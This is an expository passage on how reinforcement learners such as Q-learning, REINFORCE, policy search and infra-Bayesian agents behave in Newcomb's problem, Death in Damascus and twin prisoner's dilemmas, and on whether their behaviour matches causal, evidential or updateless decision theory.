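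Even the weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In another of their examples, where p is the probability of taking the first action, that action earns 1 − 100(p − ½)² and the second earns −100(p − ½)². Both rewards fall steeply as p moves away from ½, but the first action always earns 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. A learner can't converge to this policy, because it would have to mix two actions that aren't equally good. With enough exploration, its only possible limit is always taking the first action, which earns −24.

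### Too many ratifiable policies, or none within reach

In Newcomb's problem one action is better whatever the policy, but in the *coordination game* the better action depends on the policy. The agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Both get 2 if both choose a, both get 1 if both choose b, and otherwise they get nothing. If x is the probability of a, then a earns 2x on average and b earns 1 − x, and these are equal at x = 1/3. The three strongly ratifiable policies are always a, always b, and a with probability 1/3, which earn 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. Above 1/3, action a does better and learning tends to raise x further, while below 1/3 learning tends to lower it. The starting estimates and early luck can therefore determine whether the learner ends up with 2 or 1 per round, and both outcomes are consistent with Theorem 2.

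*Death in Damascus*, a case from Gibbard and Harper, has the opposite difficulty. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and you survive only if you are in the other city. Death has predicted your policy and goes to each city with the same probability as you do. Survival is worth 10, so if you stay in Damascus with probability d, staying earns 10(1 − d) and fleeing earns 10d. The city you are more likely to choose is therefore the worse one to be in. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5.

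An ε-greedy learner with fading exploration can't converge to the even mix, because at any moment it takes one of the two actions with probability close to 1. Theorem 2 rules out every other limit, so its policy never converges. A softmax learner can mix evenly. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. There the ratifiable policy, again the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature as a power of the number of episodes, tried many powers with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 episodes each, and counted the runs that ended with a Q-value of at least 5.5 for Aleppo. A learner that always went there would earn only 5. The learner reliably found the mixed policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and often failed if it fell faster.

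Bell and colleagues proved that a softmax learner with a falling temperature can fail to converge even if it cools slowly. Their example is a three-action bandit, the *Repellor Problem*, in which each action's expected reward is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of the next action in the cycle. The second is zero unless all three probabilities exceed 1/4, and near an even mix it is proportional to the action's own probability. The even mix is the only strongly ratifiable policy, so it is the only possible limit. But near it, whichever action is slightly more probable earns slightly more, the Q-values shift in its favour, and a softmax learner at low temperature turns a small difference in Q-values into a large difference in probabilities. By their Theorem 6, the policy almost surely never converges. The even mix is also the best policy, earning about 2 per episode, whereas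 a policy that gives any action less than 1/4 earns at most 1/3.

Their other difficult case, *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, is less artificial. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent again uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent that always plays rock always draws and scores 0, but this policy isn't ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which averages −3. That is the worst average any policy can get, because an even mix produces the fewest draws. In simulations, neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners appeared to settle. The ε-greedy learners cycled through rock, paper and scissors in increasingly long phases, so the overall share of each move also kept changing. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never converge here, but could not prove it.

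Game theorists have long known of similar behaviour in *fictitious play*, where each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This process can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may cycle forever. The parallel is exact when the opponent copies the agent's policy in a symmetric game, because a policy is then ratifiable if and only if it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is defection.

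### Frequencies without a settled policy

Bell and colleagues derive conditions on how often the learner takes each action in the long run if its policy never settles. Their results apply to bandits in which the policy is almost deterministic at any given time, as with ε-greedy. Any actions that each keep a positive share of the episodes must be equally good when adopted permanently (Theorem 7). An action whose share goes to zero, but which the learner still tries infinitely often, must do badly either when the learner tries it as an exception or when it becomes the usual choice (Theorem 9).

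A policy of two-boxing earns 5 instead of 10, so these conditions allow an ε-greedy learner to one-box nearly all the time. Suppose its Q-values are plain averages of past rewards, and it has one-boxed for so long that its one-boxing average is close to 10. Exploratory two-boxing earns 15 and eventually raises the two-boxing average just above 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor responds to the new policy by leaving the box empty, and the learner gets 5. One such reward is usually enough to bring the two-boxing average back below 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing, whose average has hardly changed. The learner switches back and forth forever, so Theorem 2 does not apply. But it switches to two-boxing only about as often as it explores, and as ε shrinks, the share of one-boxing can approach 100%.

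The softmax learner in the earlier run cannot avoid two-boxing this way, because its probabilities pass gradually through the middle of the range, where one-boxing earns much less than 10. So "Q-learning two-boxes" is true of learners whose policy converges with enough exploration, but not of every Q-learner. An earlier simulation also suggests that some learners one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified algorithms reached the "maximum expected utility solution" in Newcomb's problem, a phrase that normally means one-boxing. One-boxing is also the expected result if the predictor foresees the sampled action itself, since the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process.

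### How close ratifiability is to CDT

Ratifiability began as a repair to EDT, before its use in reinforcement learning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had built a theory of choice on conditional probabilities, without causal notions, but Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the highest conditional expected utility is not always the right one. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed choosing an act that still looks best on the assumption that one has finally decided on it.

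Jeffrey didn't define this precisely. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, does so by separating the agent's acts A from the states K that those acts can't influence. The utility of act A, on the supposition that the agent will perform act B, is

U(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A, K),

where V(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K. Act B is ratifiable if U(B | B) is at least as high as U(A | B) for every alternative A. The agent first treats its decision as evidence about the states, as EDT would, and then compares the acts with those probabilities held constant, as CDT would. Strong ratifiability does the same with a policy in the place of B. The policy determines how the predictor fills the boxes, and q_π compares the actions with the boxes filled that way. The repair to EDT thus works by bringing in a causal comparison, and Skyrms remarks that once one has the list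 of states, it is simpler to maximise causal expected utility directly.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT and ratifiability both recommend two-boxing, and neither counts the benefit of being disposed to one-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reconciliation on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, so that the predictor fills the box, even though two-boxing remains the rational act once the boxes are in place. In the bandit, the disposition is p, and raising it by 0.1 adds 0.5 to average earnings. A Q-learner learns that each act of one-boxing earns 5 less than two-boxing, but its table has no entry for the effect of p on earnings.

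Two-boxing is weak evidence for CDT in particular, however, because EDT also recommends it if the tickle defence works. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that the defence does work on an adequate model of deliberation. The coordination game separates the theories better. A learner that has settled on b is confident that the copy it plays against will also play b, so CDT tells it to continue. An EDT agent that did not yet know its own policy, and expected the copy to match it, would choose a. Skyrms makes the same point with a "nice demon" who rewards correctly predicted acts, one with 1 and the other with 2. An agent who has decided on the act worth 1 has no causal reason to switch, although EDT rated the other act higher throughout the deliberation. A Q-learner stuck on b is therefore making a mistake that CDT allows but EDT without the tickle defence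 does not.

CDT also allows choices that are not ratifiable, meaning that another option looks better once the agent has decided. Schwarz describes an agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that a white box contains a million dollars, and that otherwise it contains one dollar. Standard CDT says to open it. But once the agent decides to do so, it can infer that the predictor has almost certainly put one dollar there and a thousand in a black box, so the black box looks better. In the early 1980s, a popular response was to add a ratifiability requirement to CDT. A learner that has converged meets something like this requirement, because its Q-values reflect its actual policy. Before that, it acts more like a CDT agent with outdated beliefs about the predictor. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner acts this way forever, always leaving the city where it has recently done worse.

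Theorem 3's guarantee of a stable policy depends on letting the agent randomise. Skyrms considers a "mean demon" who predicts which of two acts an agent will choose and, if the prediction is right, inflicts a loss of 50 for one act or 100 for the other. Neither act is ratifiable. Choosing at random, with a two-thirds chance of the act that risks the smaller loss, would be ratifiable as long as the demon's prediction is uncorrelated with the outcome of the draw. Skyrms warns that one can't take this for granted, since the demon might be able to predict that outcome too.

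## What policy gradients leave out, and learners that score whole policies

A Q-learner ends up two-boxing because it compares actions rather than policies. Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient learners to further work, but a short calculation shows that the usual update rule pushes them towards two-boxing as well. This happens even though they adjust the probability of one-boxing directly and are meant to raise their average reward, which in the Newcomb bandit goes up with that probability.

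### The two terms of the gradient

Suppose the policy π depends on some adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and let r(a, π) be the expected reward of action a when the environment responds to π. In a problem with a single state, the policy earns

J = Σₐ π(a) × r(a, π)

on average. The gradient ∇J measures how fast J changes as each parameter changes. Since both factors depend on the policy, the product rule gives two terms:

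∇J = Σₐ ∇π(a) × r(a, π) + Σₐ π(a) × ∇r(a, π).

The first term is the effect of changing the action probabilities while the environment still responds to the old policy. The second is the effect of the change in the environment's response, with the action probabilities held fixed. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the second term is zero.

In the Newcomb bandit, one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p, where p is the probability of one-boxing. If p itself is the parameter, the first term is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. The second term is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10, because a higher p fills the opaque box more often whichever action the learner draws. The sum is +5, which matches the slope of the policy's earnings (5 + 5p).

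Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove a version of this for processes with many states. (This literature usually calls an environment "performative" if it responds to the policy deployed in it.) Their gradient has the classical term, plus one term for how the rewards respond to the policy and another for how the transitions respond.

### What REINFORCE estimates

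The simplest policy-gradient algorithm is *REINFORCE*, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After drawing action a and receiving reward R, it changes the parameters by

α × R × ∇log π(a),

where α is the learning rate. Since ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a) / π(a), each update moves the parameters in the direction that makes a more probable, and the division compensates for the fact that the learner draws some actions more often than others. If the independence premise holds, the average reward after drawing a is r(a, π). The average update, leaving out α, is therefore

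Σₐ π(a) × r(a, π) × ∇π(a) / π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) × r(a, π).

This is only the first term of the gradient. The textbook derivation explicitly treats everything except the policy as constant when the parameters change, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains.

Let p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is the softmax rule for two actions with a single parameter. Then ∇log π(a) is 1 − p after one-boxing and −p after two-boxing. At p = 0.9, a one-boxing draw earns 9 on average and raises θ by 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 times the learning rate. A two-boxing draw earns 14 and lowers θ by 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 times the learning rate. One-boxing draws are nine times as common, but the average update is still negative, at 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 12.6 = −0.45 times the learning rate. At any p, the average update is −5p(1 − p) times the learning rate, whereas the true slope of the learner's earnings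 with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p). The learner therefore moves in the wrong direction on average, and its earnings fall as the Q-learner's did.

The learner's updates don't detect this decline, because each one uses only that episode's action and reward, with no comparison to what the learner earned when p was higher. In the learner's experience, the second term shows up only in the rewards from earlier values of p. But the learner can't simply mix in this old data, because trajectories from a past policy would bias the estimate, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

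### When the missing term helps and when it hurts

The second term does not always oppose the first, but it does in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let c be the probability of cooperating. Raising c changes the learner's expected payoff by −1 per unit through its own action (the first term) and by +2 per unit through the copy's (the second). REINFORCE learns to defect, although a policy of cooperating earns more.

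In the coordination game against a copy, where x is the probability of the better action a, both terms equal 3x − 1. In Death in Damascus, where d is the probability of staying, both equal 10 − 20d. REINFORCE therefore follows half of the true gradient, which has the right direction. The terms are equal because the learner's payoff in these two games stays the same if it and its opponent swap actions, so a change in the opponent's probabilities affects the learner's expected payoff as much as the same change in its own. In Death in Damascus, the average update moves the policy towards the even mix from either side, so a policy-gradient learner can settle on the best policy, which an ε-greedy Q-learner can't.

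Having both terms doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. If x is below 1/3 in the coordination game, the full gradient is negative too, so a learner that follows it still gets stuck on b.

### Why learning slows near certainty

The factor p(1 − p) in the average update becomes very small when p is close to 0 or 1. A learner that almost always one-boxes rarely draws two-boxing, which would shift it away from one-boxing, and each one-boxing draw changes θ very little. With a learning rate of 0.01, and with every update taking its average value, p would take about 270 episodes to fall to 0.5 from 0.9, about 2,200 from 0.99, and about 20,000 from 0.999.

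Someone who watched a learner one-box for a few thousand episodes could easily conclude that training had taught it to one-box, when its policy was still drifting very slowly. The drift stops only at exactly p = 1. Similarly, a Q-learner that never explores can settle on any deterministic policy.

The slowdown comes from the softmax rule, not the missing term. The first term is −5 per unit of p everywhere, including at p = 1. A learner that followed the full gradient through the same softmax rule would be just as slow to leave a policy of nearly always two-boxing.

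### Baselines are not to blame

Most policy-gradient learners subtract a *baseline* b from the reward before each update. The baseline is often an estimate of the average reward, so an action becomes more likely only if its reward beat that estimate. This looks like a possible cause of the trouble, because when p goes up and the box is full more often, the average reward rises too, and subtracting it seems to cancel the improvement.

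But the expected update is the same with or without the baseline. Subtracting b changes it by

−b × Σₐ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = −b × Σₐ ∇π(a) = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1 and their changes must therefore add up to 0. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same reason and adds that baselines often reduce the variance of the updates, which is what people use them for. The result requires that b not depend on the sampled action. It can be any number the learner had before the draw, or any function of the state.

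The table shows the updates at p = 0.9, where the average reward is 9.5. The changes in θ are in multiples of the learning rate.

| | No baseline | Baseline of 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after one-boxing | +0.90 | −0.05 |
| Average change after two-boxing | −12.60 | −4.05 |
| Average change over all draws | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Variance of the change | 17.2 | 2.25 |

Drawing one-boxing makes the learner more likely to one-box without the baseline and slightly less likely with it. The average update is the same in both cases, so removing the baseline would make learning noisier but lead to the same policy.

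The opaque box works like a baseline. The learner's reward is whatever the box contains, plus 5 if the learner two-boxes. Given the policy, the contents do not depend on which action is drawn, so they cancel out of the average update just as b does. Only the 5 from the transparent box affects the average update, even if the opaque box holds a million.

### Stable policies and best policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if no other policy earns more once the environment has responded. This stability is essentially the strong ratifiability of the previous section. They prove that a learner converges to a stable policy if it repeatedly optimises its policy in the current environment, deploys the result and waits for the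 environment to respond. They prove the same for a learner that takes only one gradient step each time. Both proofs assume that the environment responds mildly to changes in the policy, and both add a penalty that keeps the learner from changing its policy too abruptly.

Their example of the gap between the two kinds of policy has one state and two actions. If the learner takes action a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, for some small ε. Always taking b is stable and earns ½. Taking a with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8, the most any policy can earn. The first term of the gradient is −2εθ and the second is ε(1 − 2θ). These cancel at θ = ¼, but a learner that follows only the first keeps reducing θ until it never takes a.

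Stability also has a version for learners whose policies never settle. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether some fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the series of environments that the learner's own policies produced. The fixed policy "does not receive its own performative effect", so this comparison leaves out the second term too. In the Newcomb bandit, always two-boxing would earn more than the learner by 5 times the learner's average probability of one-boxing, so the learner passes this test only if the share of the time it one-boxes shrinks to zero. Mandal proves that a learner which shifts probability towards actions with high accumulated Q-values passes a local form of the test, even if the environment responds in sudden jumps. In a one-state problem such as this, the local and full forms are the same, so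 that learner must end up two-boxing, unlike the ε-greedy learner of the previous section, which one-boxed nearly all the time.

### Adding the second term back

A learner can include the missing term if it knows how the environment responds. Suppose it sees what was in the opaque box after each episode and knows that the predictor fills the box with probability p. It can then treat the contents as a second action of its own and add R × ∇log P(contents) to the usual update. This addition averages 10 per unit of p.

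The algorithm of Basu and colleagues follows this principle. They tested it on a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves between squares, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds. It reached an average return of about 18, or about 11 with a bonus for randomness, while an algorithm that Mandal and colleagues designed to find stable policies stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. For the class of environments they study most closely, it puts the learner's return within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the best policy's, where γ is the discount factor. If rewards are at most 1, that is also the largest return any policy could earn.

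Real learners rarely have access to the rule that governs how their environment responds. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) studies a decision-maker whose policy leads people to change the information they submit about themselves. It splits the gradient into the same two parts and treats estimating the second, the population's response, as the critical step.

### Comparing whole policies

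The alternative, *direct policy search*, is to try several policies and measure how much reward each one gets. It does not need to explain why one policy did better than another, so it can take account of how the environment responds to a policy without modelling that response. *Evolution strategies*, a common form of direct policy search, add random noise to the parameters to produce a batch of trial policies, run each one, and move the parameters towards those that got the most reward.

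Whether this captures the second term depends on what the predictor reads. Suppose the learner's current policy one-boxes with probability 0.5, and the learner tries policies that one-box with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

| Trial policy | Earnings if the predictor reads the trial policy | Earnings if the predictor reads the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 7 | 8 |
| p = 0.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Estimated slope | +5 | −5 |

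If the predictor reads each trial policy, the comparison gives the full slope. If it reads only the policy that the trials are scattered around, the box is full half the time in both trials, and the comparison gives only the first term. The comparison also gives only the first term when the environment responds slowly, as when a self-driving car's reputation takes weeks to reflect a change in its driving.

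Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, base an algorithm on such comparisons. The algorithm estimates the full gradient from what pairs of nearby policies earn, and Chen and Huang prove that it reaches the performatively optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the learner to visit every state often enough. It also requires the objective to include a reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus, that is large relative to the environment's response. The best policy for this modified objective may not be the best for the original one. In the Newcomb bandit, for example, an entropy bonus with a weight of 5 would make it optimal to one-box only 73% of the time.

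Comparing whole policies also takes many episodes. In the example above, the trial policies differ by 1 in average earnings, but the reward varies from 0 to 15 between episodes. The learner would need about 240 episodes with each policy before the expected difference was twice its standard error, and this would give it the slope for only one parameter. Bell and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, training a network to predict a policy's earnings from a description of it, but they consider it unclear how practical this is.

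They also note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb's problem mostly let the learner assign values to policies, and found that such a learner converges to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. One could equally call this CDT applied to the policy.

### Updateless decision theory

A third label comes from *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent works out which complete policy, covering every observation it might make, would have been best to adopt before it observed anything. It then follows that policy rather than deciding afresh after each observation.

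The difference matters if both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An agent that sees the million and reasons from that point takes both boxes. A UDT agent compares policies as they stood before it saw the boxes. A policy of leaving the $1,000 yields $1,000,000 and a policy of taking it yields $1,000, so the UDT agent leaves it even when it can see the million.

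*Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) proposed a model in which an agent predicts the whole course of an episode from its policy. In a forum discussion in December 2015, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that EDT and CDT differ only if the choice of policy is correlated with the environment in some way other than through its effects. As he read the model, the policy mattered only through the actions it produced, so EDT, CDT and UDT would all agree.

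He suggested that forgetful agents might be an exception. If an agent keeps no record of where it has been, its policy affects which situation it is probably in now as well as what happens next. As far as he knew, people used only direct policy search for such problems. He wrote that if episodes are independent, direct policy search "is the same as UDT (not CDT)".

The best-known problem of this kind is the absent-minded driver. A driver comes to two identical exits in turn, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability q at each exit, he earns 4q(1 − q) + q² on average, which is highest at q = 2/3. A driver who reasons from where he is must decide how likely it is that this is the first exit, and that probability depends on q.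 Direct policy search tries different values of q and keeps the best one, which doesn't require working out which exit he is at.

IAFF-User-111 answered that the model assigned a probability to each course of events given a policy, and that these probabilities could include non-causal correlations. Christiano agreed that he had misread it, and that this more general kind of model would distinguish between the theories after all.

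His brief remark about direct policy search holds only under certain conditions. Episodes must be independent, which they are not if other drivers remember yesterday's policy. The predictor must also make a new prediction for each trial. If it had read the agent's code once, years ago, and filled the boxes for all future episodes, no trial policy would change their contents, so direct policy search would learn to two-box. UDT would still recommend one-boxing, on the grounds that the old prediction depended on the same reasoning that the agent is carrying out now.

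### Infra-Bayesian agents

The most recent learner to score whole policies comes from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. *Infra-Bayesianism* is meant for cases where the agent has no basis for some of these probabilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, rates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest rating. If it knows only that one slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, it plays the second, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payout.

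The theory also changes how the agent learns from observations. When a Bayesian agent rules out a possibility, that possibility no longer affects its choices. An infra-Bayesian agent instead adds a constant to each hypothesis, equal to the reward it had expected in the cases it has now ruled out. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start, which is also the aim of UDT.

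In the Newcomb test, the agent has a list of candidate policies, each with a different probability p of one-boxing. It calculates the expected reward of each policy, taking the predictor's response into account, then chooses the best and draws an action from it. The transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor fills it with probability p, and one with α = 0.5 fills it half the time, whatever p is.

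Raising p lowers the agent's expected reward by 1 per unit through its own action and raises it by 10(2α − 1) per unit through the predictor. The second effect is larger when α is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this point and earned the highest possible average reward at every accuracy tested. REINFORCE would respond only to the first effect and drift towards two-boxing even with a perfect predictor.

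However, the result is little evidence about learning, because the designers gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which they acknowledge left it nothing to learn. An agent that knows this much has only one hypothesis to consider, so its worst-case expected reward is the same as its expected reward. Any program that scored policies with the same formula would have one-boxed too. The agent also observes nothing before it chooses, so it never uses the special update rule, as it would in a version with two transparent boxes.

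Other experiments do use the worst-case rule, but on slot machines that don't predict anything. In one, the better-paying machine might carry a small risk of losing 1,000. In worlds where this risk was nearly always present, a Bayesian agent that had assigned it a probability of 1% ended a median of about 610 short of the best policy, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. In worlds that were nearly always safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 short, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs. All the experiments used problems with a single state. An agent that has to learn a predictor's rule from experience in an environment with many states would need methods that the designers leave to future work.

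## When the sampled action itself is correlated with the environment

In most of the cases so far, a predictor or copy could respond to the learner's policy but had no information about which action the learner would draw from it. If it does have such information and the learning rule is unchanged, the same algorithms learn to cooperate with their copies and to take one box, provided the correlation is strong enough.

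### Twins with a shared seed

Computers usually get their random numbers from a *pseudo-random number generator*, a formula that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so two copies of a program with the same policy, seed and observations will draw the same action.

Suppose a learner plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In a fraction s of the episodes, the copy has the same random seed as the learner. In the rest, the copy has its own seed and samples independently from the same policy, which cooperates with probability p. The learner can't tell the two kinds of episode apart.

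When the learner cooperates, a copy with the same seed cooperates too, and the learner gets 1. A copy with its own seed gives it 2p − 1 on average. When the learner defects, it gets 0 against a copy with the same seed and an average of 2p against a copy with its own. So on average

- cooperating earns s + (1 − s)(2p − 1), and
- defecting earns (1 − s) × 2p.

Cooperating therefore earns 2s − 1 more than defecting, whatever p is. If s is 0.6 and p is 0.5, cooperating earns 0.6 and defecting earns 0.4. A Q-learner's running averages track these two numbers, and the average REINFORCE update is the learning rate times (2s − 1) × p(1 − p). Both algorithms move towards cooperation if s is above one half and towards defection if it is below.

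The causal comparison is the same as before. If an engineer forced the learner to cooperate, the copy would still do whatever its own generator produced, and the learner would get one point less than if it had been forced to defect. CDT therefore recommends defecting at every s. The seed influences both the learner's action and the copy's, so it is a confounder, like the lesion in the smoking case. In the proof that a random draw works like an intervention, the second line no longer follows from the first.

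At s = 0.6, the learner does what EDT recommends and CDT advises against. It doesn't follow FDT either, because it defects at s = 0.3. FDT applied to the policy recommends cooperating at every value of s, since always cooperating earns 1 per episode and always defecting earns 0, whether or not the copies share a seed.

The change comes from how the policy gradient divides between its two terms. The policy earns p per episode on average, so the full slope is 1 at every s. REINFORCE follows the first term, 2s − 1, and leaves out the second, 2(1 − s). Sharing the seed more often moves the copy's contribution from the second term to the first. At s = 1 the second term is zero, so REINFORCE follows the full gradient.

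A learner that could see whether the seeds matched would keep separate averages for the two kinds of episode. It would learn to cooperate when they matched and defect when they didn't, and would earn s on average. When s is 0.6, this informed learner earns 0.6 and the uninformed one earns 1. When s is 0.4, the informed learner earns 0.4 and the uninformed one earns 0.

### A predictor that foresees the draw

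In the matching version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the sampled action with accuracy c. It puts 10 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, and the transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing then earns 10c on average, and two-boxing earns 5 + 10(1 − c) = 15 − 10c. One-boxing is better if c is above 0.75. At c = 0.9 it earns 9, and two-boxing earns 6.

Neither average depends on the policy, so a Q-learner that explores enough settles on one-boxing, just as it would settle on the better of two slot machines. The threshold also agrees with the twin case. If the learner cooperates half the time, its copy's action matches its own with probability s + (1 − s)/2, which is 0.75 when s is one half.

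A predictor's track record doesn't reveal what c is for a particular learner. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows this with human participants who randomise. Half take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee anyone's draw. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it is right 80% of the time, both for those who one-box and for those who two-box.

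A participant who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can still work out that her opaque box is full. She therefore knows that the predictor will be right if she draws one-boxing and wrong if she draws two-boxing. With 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the other, she would get 10 from one-boxing or 15 from two-boxing. A learner with that policy would be pushed towards two-boxing even though the predictor's 80% success rate is above the 75% threshold. The result depends on whether the predictor succeeds by foreseeing the draw, which its overall success rate doesn't show.

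Nozick avoided the issue by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this as odd as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. His own statement of the problem requires that nothing a participant knows changes the predictor's accuracy, given the act she chooses. Unpredictable randomisation violates this, so for such cases he considers requiring only that the predictor be right with the stated probability before she knows the result of the draw.

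### What a Markov decision process does not record

Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the agent's action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They add that an ordinary Markov decision process can model these versions.

In this process with c = 0.9, one-boxing yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing yields 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 otherwise.

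A slot machine with two levers could have exactly these payout probabilities, with each payout depending on dice that roll after the player pulls a lever. This slot machine and the Newcomb problem are the same Markov decision process. Under CDT, however, the player should pull the first lever, because that causes the higher average payout, while the participant in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. A rule that takes only the decision process as input therefore cannot follow CDT in both cases.

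A learner has even less information, since it sees a sample of actions and rewards rather than the full distributions. More data wouldn't help, because the two situations generate identical records. The learner would need either outside knowledge to tell them apart, such as that someone sealed the box in advance, or a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. If a coin flip that the predictor couldn't foresee chose the learner's action, two-boxing would earn 5 more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, while the slot machine would pay out as before.

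### Is reward learning evidential?

All this supports the thesis that reward learning is evidential. Oesterheld observes in his 2018 note that counterfactuals are untestable, since nobody who takes one box finds out what two would have brought. An agent can still do whatever has been followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. Oesterheld's result is that this procedure, often called the *law of effect*, leads to EDT, so experience can favour one decision theory even though counterfactuals can't be tested.

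He calls the result trivial to prove. One proof starts with an agent that faces a long series of problems. In each problem, the hidden state, action and reward come from the same joint distribution, independently of the other problems, and every action keeps occurring. By the law of large numbers, the average reward that followed action a approaches E[R | A=a]. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore eventually pick the one with the highest E[R | A=a]. If rewards measure utility, this is the action EDT recommends. The proof doesn't depend on why the action and reward are correlated.

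This argument depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed distribution. Once the agent begins to choose by its averages, its actions have a new cause, and the correlation that produced those averages might disappear. The correlation survives with a shared seed or a predictor that foresees the draw, because the draw itself is correlated with the environment and the agent is still drawing. With a predictor that responds only to the policy, the distribution changes as the agent learns.

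The note is compatible with the argument for CDT, which covers only independent draws. When the draws are not independent, EDT correctly predicts what the learner will do. Oesterheld thought the result worth stating partly because people often find this characterisation of EDT surprising. In his 2019 paper on approval-directed agents, however, he left open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms, and he cited the note only as preliminary work.

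### The dispute over repeated Newcomb problems

In an August 2019 comment on Finnveden's (2019) forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", even though reinforcement learning naively looks like CDT. On her account, the agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear.

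Finnveden replied that he, like Oesterheld, thought model-free learning arrives at the EDT policy in most or all situations, and that he wasn't sure in what sense it looked like CDT. Kosoy answered that in the learner's model of the world, past actions and observations cause later observations, but nothing causes the actions, because the agent sets them freely.

Kosoy and Finnveden expected the same behaviour, but Kosoy described a CDT agent whose beliefs about physical causation are false, and Finnveden described an EDT agent that needs no causal beliefs. Nothing inside a program that stores two averages could show which description is right. Kosoy's broader complaint was that philosophers give an agent a finished causal model and ask what it should choose, whereas a realistic agent has to learn its model. In a standard Newcomb problem, the agent knows that its choice can't affect what is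 in the box, but a learner with only its own record of actions and rewards has no grounds for believing this.

Kosoy qualified her "any" later in the thread. She expected the agent to converge to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. She said the agent will one-box if the predictor learns from its past choices, because it will find out that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled.

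This last case involves ordinary causation. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the learner one-boxed in the previous round, and the learner remembers what it did. One-boxing then loses 5 now and gains 10 in the next round, so it is worthwhile, and CDT recommends it, if the discount factor is above 0.5. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected that if rounds are far apart, an agent that discounts the future steeply might two-box every time while wishing it were predictably a one-boxer. Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, since it prefers a gain now to a larger one later. A learner that one-boxes in a repeated game is therefore evidence for the evidential thesis only if its earlier choices don't influence later predictions.

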